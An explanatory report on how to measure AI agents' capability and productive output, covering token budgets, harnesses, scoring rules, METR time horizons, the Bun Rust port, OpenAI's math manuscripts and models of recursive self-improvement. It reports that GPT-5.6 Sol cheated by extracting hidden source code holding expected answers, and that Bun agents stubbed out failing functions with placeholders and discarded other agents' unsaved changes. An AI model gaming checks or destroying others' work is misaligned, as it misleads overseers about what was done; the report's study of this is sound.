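With six runs per task, the standard error of the difference falls below 3 points, which is half the size of the effect. That takes 4,800 runs across the eight combinations. If a low-budget run costs $1 and a high-budget run $10, the test costs $26,400.

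Finer questions, such as whether a larger budget helps the team more with the new model, cost much more to answer. Raising the budget increases the team's effect by 5 points with the old model (from −2 to 3) and by 9 with the new one (from −3 to 6). The 4-point difference between those increases depends on all eight scores, and reducing its standard error to 2 points could take 50 runs per task and cost $220,000.

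More runs on the same 100 tasks also don't show whether the result holds for other tasks. If suitable tasks are available, running 600 tasks once each estimates the average effect better than running 100 tasks six times. Repeated runs are still needed to measure how reliably a system solves any one task.

Measuring the three separately requires testing every combination of them on the same tasks, which records of ordinary use don't provide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on how the company's researchers use agents, estimates that the agents' success rate on tasks that take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

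### Tokens, dollars and hours

An equal budget can mean equal tokens, dollars, waiting time or agent-hours, and the choice can determine which system ranks first. Suppose three systems reach the same score. Every agent writes 100 tokens a second, and the main model costs $10 per million tokens. In the third system, the lead agent writes 200,000 tokens, and three workers using a model that costs $1 per million tokens write 600,000 each.

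| | Tokens | Price | Time | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 million | $10 | 2.8 hours | 2.8 |
| Four agents, all on the main model | 2 million | $20 | 1.4 hours | 5.6 |
| Main model with three cheap workers | 2 million | $3.80 | 1.7 hours | 5.6 |

The single agent uses the fewest tokens, the mixed team is the cheapest, and the team that uses only the main model is the fastest.

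Token counts work well for comparing budgets or agent organisations that use the same model, but less well for comparing different models. Models use different amounts of compute per token and split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

Measuring in dollars allows comparisons between models and can include costs other than inference. METR's "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. It counts human labour, inference and the compute for experiments. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each one-per-cent speedup. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and if the true cost were higher, the agents would stay competitive at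 larger budgets.

A dollar figure also needs a date and a note of which prices it uses. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 in October, but this is at the list prices customers pay, which may be very different from what the computation costs OpenAI.

Waiting time matters to users, but it also depends on how busy the provider's servers are. Agent-hours measure how long agents work, but not how much they do. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work as an "agent workday", and its researchers went from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per person per day. In one agent workday, an agent produces 1.4 million tokens if it writes 50 a second and 5.8 million if it writes 200 a second. An agent that spends the day waiting for a training run to finish may write very few.

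In 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI proposed that developers publish capability curves, which plot performance against inference compute, instead of single scores. The invented example would then have four curves, one for each combination of model and organisation, and readers could compare them at any budget the test covered. Outsiders can't calculate the compute of a model whose size is secret, so they would have to plot tokens or dollars instead. A curve for a new model in a new team would still combine the effects of the model and the team unless the developer also published a curve for the new model alone.

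### The harness as a fourth variable

The harness can affect a score more than the token budget or the number of agents. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives the model's results under two harnesses. ARC Prize runs the benchmark, which consists of games with unexplained rules. Its Standard harness is the same for all providers and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it can continue.

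| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

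The best-known results, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The harness makes a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

Here too, the credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes are made. Going from low effort on the Standard harness to maximum effort on the Provider Adapter adds 81.1 points. Raising effort accounts for 45.2 of those points if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes last. In the invented example, a better model increased the gain from a larger budget, whereas here the better harness nearly eliminates the gain from extra effort, partly because scores on the Provider Adapter are already close to 100%.

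Higher spending doesn't explain the harness gain either. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter cost a third less than the Standard harness. It was about 3.7 times as fast across the public and semi-private games at all effort settings. On the games Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens.

The costs show that an effort setting is a poor stand-in for a budget. On both harnesses, Astra cost the least at maximum effort and the most with no reasoning. A plausible explanation is that a model that thinks longer makes fewer moves, and each move requires processing the game's history again.

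OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports the gain for both settings together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

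The Decoder compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison isn't like for like, because the 38.3% comes from the public games and Opus 5's score is official. The public games were apparently easier for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% officially with the same harness.

François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as evaluators report them and the cost. According to MINT Research, he rules out harnesses built specifically for the benchmark. A test with Duke University shows why. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the ability in the familiar game evidently came from the people who wrote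 the harness.

A shared harness isn't necessarily neutral either, since it may discard something that only some companies' models rely on. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses for its leaderboard. Comparisons of two models should do the same, because a model that leads on the Standard harness may fall behind when each provider uses its own settings.

### Scoring rules

Evaluators can also get very different results from the same runs. ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100%. If the human needed 10 actions and the model 20, the score is 25%. When the benchmark was released in March, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. In its September comparison of Astra with people, ARC Prize used the median among players who finished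 the level. If that median player needed 14 actions, the same 20-action run would score 49%.

ARC Prize also revised five metrics after Astra's launch, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone citing a score from this benchmark therefore needs to give the date of the rules as well as the name of the harness.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a more extreme case. In June, METR (2026) measured the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, using its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

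| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, a 24-fold gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

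Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, so the result is probably too low. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the remaining ones are representative, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also believes that the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, in which case the effect of the scoring rule depends on the harness.

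Even when a model doesn't cheat, its horizon is hard to measure if it can solve most of the available tasks. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its abilities ended.

### METR's November update

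The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, which METR did in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The update evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research. METR kept its basic method but added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report by MIT Technology Review.

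Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its employees didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR has estimated how long people would take on the longer tasks, which adds a new source of error. If a task labelled as 200 hours actually takes 100, a horizon based on such tasks will be twice as long as it should be. On the judgement tasks, a score of zero for the evaluation designs depends on the standards of METR's staff, and would be more informative alongside the share of human proposals that the same people find useful.

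Changing the tasks also breaks the comparison with older results. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it acknowledged that the new tasks slightly changed what it was estimating. Part of any jump in results between the old and new suites can therefore come from the tasks, unless METR also runs the older models on the new tasks.

Tasks from real work can give much shorter time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. METR-style horizons extrapolated from a general capability index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam notes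 that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three to four, which could come from messier tasks, errors in the extrapolation, or both.

### What a published result should state

A reader can't repeat or interpret a result without knowing at least the following:

- the exact model, its effort setting and the date of the test
- the token budget per task, whether the agent knew it, and how much the agent actually used
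- the number of agents, their roles and how they merged their work, with every agent's tokens in the total
- the harness and its version, including its tools and what it keeps in memory
- the set of tasks and its version, and how many tasks it contains
- the scoring rule, including how the evaluator treated cheating and whether agents got feedback
- the number of runs per task and the margin of error
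- the cost in dollars, with the date of the prices, and the time taken
- who ran the test, and whether the developer could block publication.

The last item can matter even when the evaluator is independent. METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol required OpenAI to review and approve the post. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

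### Cheaper designs

Experimenters often save money by running only half the combinations, chosen so that every setting appears equally often. In the invented example, they might run the new model alone on the low budget (35%), the old model alone on the high budget (30%), the old model in a team on the low budget (18%) and the new model in a team on the high budget (66%). The two team results average 42% and the two single-agent results 32.5%, so teams seem to add 9.5 points. Across all eight combinations, teams add only 1 point on average. In the half-size test, the new model's better use of a large budget shows up as a benefit of teams. This design is risky here because better models sometimes gain more from extra tokens.

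A narrower question is safer. A customer who has already chosen the new model needs to test only its four combinations, which costs $13,200 with six runs per task. In these tests, using the team lowers the score by 3 points on the low budget and raises it by 6 on the high one.

Evaluators can also reuse runs. AISI's method draws a whole capability curve, rather than two points, from the high-budget runs alone. This saves only $2,400 of the $26,400, because low-budget runs are cheap. A few real low-budget runs would show whether the curve understates performance at small budgets. Stored runs of a single agent can also stand in for a team of independent agents. The evaluator draws four runs at random, cuts each off at a quarter of the budget and applies the merging rule, so only teams that communicate need new runs.

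A developer that has already tested its old and new systems can learn a lot by testing two more combinations: the new model in the old system, and the old model in the new system. In the example, these score 35% and 33%, compared with 20% for the old system and 66% for the new one. The new model therefore adds 15 points if it is changed first and 33 if it is changed last. Testing all eight combinations would widen that range only slightly, to 14–33 points.

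## When added compute becomes lasting work

A system's benchmark score can rise from 60% to 90% without leaving anything behind, because evaluators normally discard the outputs once they have scored them. People who pay for more tokens or more agents usually want a program or a proof that will still be useful next month. Cumulative productive work is output that passes three tests:

- It passes a check, such as a test suite, a proof checker or an expert's review.
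- Someone keeps it or uses it.
- Later work can build on it, because it makes that work cheaper or possible at all.

Tokens, messages, commits (saved changes to a program's code) and benchmark passes can all increase without any of this:

| What increased | Example | Why it doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts at Erdős conjectures, at over $500 each | No proof passed the checker |
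| Messages | Ten agents discuss who should edit a file, and none of them edits it | There is no output to check |
| Commits | One agent adds a working feature, and another overwrites it an hour later | Nobody kept it |
| Benchmark passes | An agent correctly repairs a copy of a program, and the evaluator deletes the copy | Nobody uses it or can build on it |

A failed attempt can still contribute something if the agent records why it failed and other agents avoid that route.

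### Why long jobs fall apart

Suppose a job has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and any error spoils the result. The agent then completes the job with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length of job it completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, the figure is about 693 steps, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

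Checks let the agent keep the parts it got right. Suppose a job has 690 steps at 99% reliability, and a check takes as much compute as five steps and catches every error. When a stretch of work fails its check, the agent repeats only that stretch.

| The agent checks after every | Average total work, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 4,180 |
| 23 steps | 1,060 |
| 69 steps | 1,480 |
| 690 steps (only at the end) | 714,000 |

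Checking after every step wastes effort, but checking only at the end is far worse. The quality of the check matters too. If it misses one faulty stretch of steps in ten, an agent that checks every 23 steps will still leave an error in the finished job about 54% of the time.

Agents can also damage work that has already passed its check. Suppose an agent finishes ten parts of a program an hour but also breaks 2% of the existing parts each hour. The program stops growing at 500 working parts, because the agent then breaks ten parts an hour, as many as it adds. Ten such agents would add 100 parts an hour and break 20% of the existing ones, so the program would reach the same limit sooner. Tests that catch and reverse 90% of the breakages would raise the limit to 5,000 parts.

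This damage has several causes. When a harness condenses a long history, the summary may leave out why an odd-looking line of code is there, and the agent may later delete the line. Agents working at the same time can overwrite each other's changes, as in the merge conflicts of Cursor's old system. If nobody writes down a decision, another agent may make the opposite one, and someone then has to redo part of the work.

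A trial in the video game Minecraft is a weak but clear illustration. Researchers from Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and Olam Labs gave 50 agents three hours to build a thriving civilisation. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, zombies killed many agents on the first night, and the colony abandoned many ambitious early projects. Four agents took 11 minutes to choose a "sole fertilizer operator", whose job was to put one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. The researchers said this resembled what they had seen with coding agents. But they didn't vary the size of the colony, so the trial can't show whether five agents would have built more.

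*Project Sid* (2024) had reported more encouraging results from Minecraft colonies, whose agents developed specialised roles, changed their collective rules and spread a religion. By those measures, giving an agent a role such as fertiliser operator might count as progress, but roles and rules help only if the colony then builds something it keeps.

### Twice as many pull requests

Companies keep better records of which work lasts. Developers usually propose changes as a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. A merged pull request has therefore passed some kind of check, and someone has decided to keep it.

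*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company didn't limit how many tokens developers could use. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

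Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' preferred model, AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase; the total rise also includes trends that affected everyone. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, then kept growing with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, but neither result was significant at the 5% level.

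The company seems to have kept most of the extra work. The share of pull requests that it merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more pieces.

However, people checked a smaller share of it. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and 21% had a written comment from a human reviewer, down from about 39%. An AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The steady merge rate is weaker evidence of quality because the standard for merging may have changed. The steady share of reversals is better evidence, but it misses defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to change later.

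Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool by then, rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period. If the spending caused the whole increase, each additional pull request still cost only about $45 in tokens, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time.

The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (projects' code collections) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. This is discouraging, because a company's old code holds the most accumulated work to build on. He and colleagues can't say whether age is the cause, because the newer repositories also use more modern technology.

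Human review has declined outside this company too. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that when a person wrote a pull request with AI, developers usually closed it without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects. The share of pull requests that people reviewed was a median of 8 percentage points lower for AI-written ones than for others, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

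### More code than releases

Merged code still has to reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from writing it to releasing it. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

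| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Files changed | 3.9-fold |
| Commits | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | 1.3-fold |

The further a measure is from typing code, the less it increased. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage that gives equal weight to code (X) and human effort (H), this elasticity gives an output of

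Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, whereas doubling both X and H doubles it. The equal weights are only an illustration, but in any such stage, more code alone can raise output only so far.

The number of releases may understate the gain, because a team that releases a new version every month may keep to that schedule and put more features into each one. To see whether people used the extra software, Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose overall, though it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to reach even a modest audience.

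Either the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data fit both explanations. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for their own use. An app that saves one office an hour a day counts as lasting work even if nobody else downloads it.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) examined over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has increased quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of what AI writes may therefore replace code that people would have written anyway. That can save time, but it doesn't produce more software unless developers use the time for other work.

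### Bun's million checks

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a better example of compute turning into lasting work. It had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig and often had memory bugs, many of which the Rust language would catch before the program could run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how he used up to 64 agents at a time to translate it into Rust in 11 days. The agents used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, made by Anthropic, which employs Sumner and bought Bun in December 2025.

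Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks. As Simon Willison (2026) points out, the tests were in TypeScript, so they could also check a version of Bun written in another language. The agents used the old program to see what each part should do and the tests to find out whether the new version did it.

Sumner also had the agents record decisions in guides before they started. One guide explained how to translate common Zig patterns, and another listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, one agent set aside unsaved changes, another restored some, and a third ran a command that discards them. Sumner banned those commands and split the work among four separate copies of the code.

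The checks needed supervision too. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. At least two agents reviewed each change without seeing the author's reasoning. In the later test runs, failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version once everything passed on all six platforms, and he checked that the agents hadn't skipped any tests.

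Even so, users ran into errors that the tests had missed. Sumner counted 19 known regressions (things that had worked before the port), all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, an agent had set a storage limit to a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase should replace it. Nobody replaced it, so Bun could store only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and real projects reached the lower limit.

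By July 2026, the port was available as a preview and had been part of Claude Code since June. Willison found the new version number in his own copy of Claude Code. Anthropic owns both products, but Prisma, a database company, had also launched a public beta on the new version.

There are early signs that later work can build on the port. The old version leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program used it to bundle a project. The team had tried to fix this in Zig but wasn't confident enough to merge the fix. They fixed the leak in Rust, which frees memory automatically when the program no longer needs it.

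The agents' tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. At $120 an hour and 2,000 hours each, their labour would have cost $720,000, more than four times as much as the tokens, not counting Sumner's own time. This is Anthropic's account of its own model, and the task suited agents unusually well. Few projects start with a working program that defines the right behaviour and a million checks that the new version must pass.

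### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has produced mathematical results much faster than people can check them. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

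Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs. If that share applies to the 372 families, about 216 of them lack a Lean proof. The model produced those 216 with the equivalent of about 650 hours of ChatGPT Pro. If checking each one takes an expert a 40-hour week, checking them all will take more than 8,600 hours, or over four years for one person. Many experts would share the work, but only a few may be able to judge any one paper.

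The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but people may still find more errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors that could be serious.

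The withdrawn papers also show why building on unchecked work is risky, because errors compound from paper to paper as they do across an agent's steps. If each result in a chain of ten has a 95% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the whole chain has only about a 60% chance of being correct.

Mathematicians may not want a correct proof or be able to learn from it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that mathematicians have also questioned whether the proofs are clear enough for others to build on. They can cite a theorem once Lean has verified it, even if nobody understands the proof, but they (or another AI system) have to understand its method to reuse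 it on another problem.

OpenAI used Lean to formalise the proofs in a smaller batch, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and took responsibility for their correctness. By contrast, it describes the 722 manuscripts as raw research data and says that some of those without a Lean proof may contain errors. Some of the manuscripts will probably turn out to be important, but it's too early to count most of them as lasting work until somebody has checked and understood them.

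### When extra compute accumulates

Extra compute is more likely to produce lasting work when checking the work takes little effort compared with doing it, and when agents can't pass the check without doing the work. Bun's tests could check in hours what would have taken people months to review, but checking more than half of the mathematical results still requires a mathematician's time or a new formal proof. Somebody also has to want the result, and agents working on the same code need a shared record of decisions and a way to stop one agent from undoing another's changes.

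Without a quick way to check work, adding agents may just lengthen the review queue. If agents produce 100 changes a day and people can review 40, doubling the number of agents doesn't increase the number of changes reviewed. If the company instead builds automatic tests that can settle half of the original 100, people can review 40 of the remaining 50, and the total checked rises to 90 a day.

Some of the extra compute can therefore go into checking. In Bun's compiler-error phase, half of the agents in each group only reviewed changes. After OpenAI's 88-hour Navier–Stokes run, formalising and verifying the claimed solution took another 17 hours, according to Mint. Formal proofs can be much harder to produce than that, as with the solution to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

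### Delayed or lost

Review and adoption may take longer than writing code or proofs. He et al. compare their results with the spread of computers in companies from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after a delay and once companies had reorganised their work. At the company they studied, pull requests took ten months to double. The newest agents in Demirer et al.'s data have had little time to affect releases, and three months may be too short for a useful app to find users. OpenAI is still adding formal proofs to its collection and plans workshops to help mathematicians understand the results.

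A recent lack of reviewers is a reasonable explanation for this pattern, but it can't be the whole reason, because the pattern also appears with autocomplete, the oldest of these tools, which has been widely available since 2022. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete increased lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by only 10%. Their method compares developers before and after they adopt a tool, so it could miss benefits that take years to appear.

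Catching up also requires review capacity to grow faster than the amount of new work. At He and colleagues' company, new work grew faster, and automatic review filled most of the gap. If AI reviewers are good enough, the shortage of human reviewers may not matter much. The flat share of reversals is mildly encouraging, but a better test would compare defects over several years in code that people reviewed and code that only an AI reviewed.

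The same approach would work for apps and mathematics. If the only problem is slow adoption, apps launched since mid-2025 should gain more users in their second and third years than older apps did at that age, and mathematicians should start using results from the 722 manuscripts in new proofs. If most of the additional output isn't useful, it won't gain users even with more time.

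## Whether the gains compound in AI research

Gains in AI research can compound because a better training method produces a better model, which can then help find the next method. By contrast, rewriting Bun in Rust didn't make the agents that rewrote it any better at programming. People in the field call this kind of compounding recursive self-improvement. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which each round of improvement arrives sooner than the one before.

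A large boost to research isn't enough to cause an explosion. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the boost has to keep growing or progress slows again.

### The standard growth model

Economists usually model research with an equation like this one, here applied to AI software:

growth rate of S = c × L^a × E^b × S^(−β)

S is software quality, meaning how much a model can do with a given amount of compute. L is research labour, E is the compute available for experiments, and c is a constant. The exponents a and b measure how strongly progress responds to labour and experiment compute. If a is 0.5, for example, four times the labour doubles the rate of progress. Duplicated work lowers a, as it lowers λ for a team of agents.

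The last power, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers with the same chips improve the software at half their former percentage rate once it is four times as good.

As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI did all of it, software that was twice as efficient could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L would grow in proportion to S. With a fixed number of chips, the growth rate would then be proportional to S^(a − β), and each doubling of S would take 2^(β − a) times as long as the previous one. In this invented example, the first doubling takes 12 months and β is 0.5:

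| Doubling of S | Time if a = 0.8 | Time if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 27.6 months |
| All five | 41 months | 95 months |

When a is 0.8, the formula gives infinitely good software after about 64 months. In practice, something missing from the formula, such as the time a training run takes, would limit progress before then. When a is 0.2, progress never stops, but each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

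Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, that forecasters usually estimate the ratio of a to β from history. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in research inputs must have just offset the growing difficulty of new ideas. The ratio is then the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of inputs. If software efficiency triples every year while inputs double, the ratio is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. A ratio above 1 means the loop speeds up.

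But those inputs include both labour and compute for experiments. If both doubled every year and mattered equally, labour accounted for only half of the 1.6. With a fixed number of chips, the ratio then falls to about 0.8 and progress slows, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. The same history can therefore support either column of the table, depending on how much experiments matter.

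### What more researchers add

In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues assume that extra labour helps a great deal. According to Naam, they assume that each doubling of effective research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6 when the level of software is held fixed, which corresponds to a = 1.38. The loop would then speed up unless β was also above 1.38.

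Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's illustrative model makes the strong assumption that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so a is 1. Ord's estimate for small teams of agents implies that doubling the team makes it only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. However, "effective" labour may include better researchers as well as more of them, and making every researcher smarter could help more than adding copies.

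Trammell has a different objection to the standard models, which assume that each doubling of research labour speeds up progress by the same factor, however many researchers there already are. If that factor were 2.6, a million-fold increase in labour would fit a year's progress into less than a fifth of a second. The assumption may be reasonable for much smaller increases, but an intelligence explosion involves very large ones.

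Trammell's example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers test ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology, and counts Anthropic's agent teams among them. The research effort that counts is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that can be used at the same time with current tools.

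If this capacity keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it grows somewhat more slowly, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In the a = 0.8 column of the table, each doubling of S takes less time than the last only if the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises by more than 54% per doubling.

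Two things limit this capacity in AI research. Training runs contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips don't shorten that sequence. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, as any team of agents does.

On the other hand, agents share their work much faster than people do, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in capacity when machines take over research. His argument applies only to adding researchers. Each AI researcher could also get smarter, which would speed up research even if no more of them could work at once.

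Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how fast this capacity grows. He suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the limit.

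### More tokens, not many more experiments

OpenAI's figures suggest that large increases in AI activity produce little extra research. By Naam's reading, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship is a power law, its exponent is about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take roughly 1,200 times the tokens.

That probably makes the conversion look worse than it is. Researchers who barely used agents at the start can increase their token use 124-fold and still not use very many tokens. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips each researcher gets, which using more tokens doesn't change, and researchers could learn more from the same number of experiments if they designed them better.

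Kirgis and colleagues (2026) assessed the quality of research done by AI agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The agents worked on questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a small sample, but the result fits METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. If judgement takes up half the time in a research project and people still do it at the same speed, even instant engineering can only make the project twice as fast.

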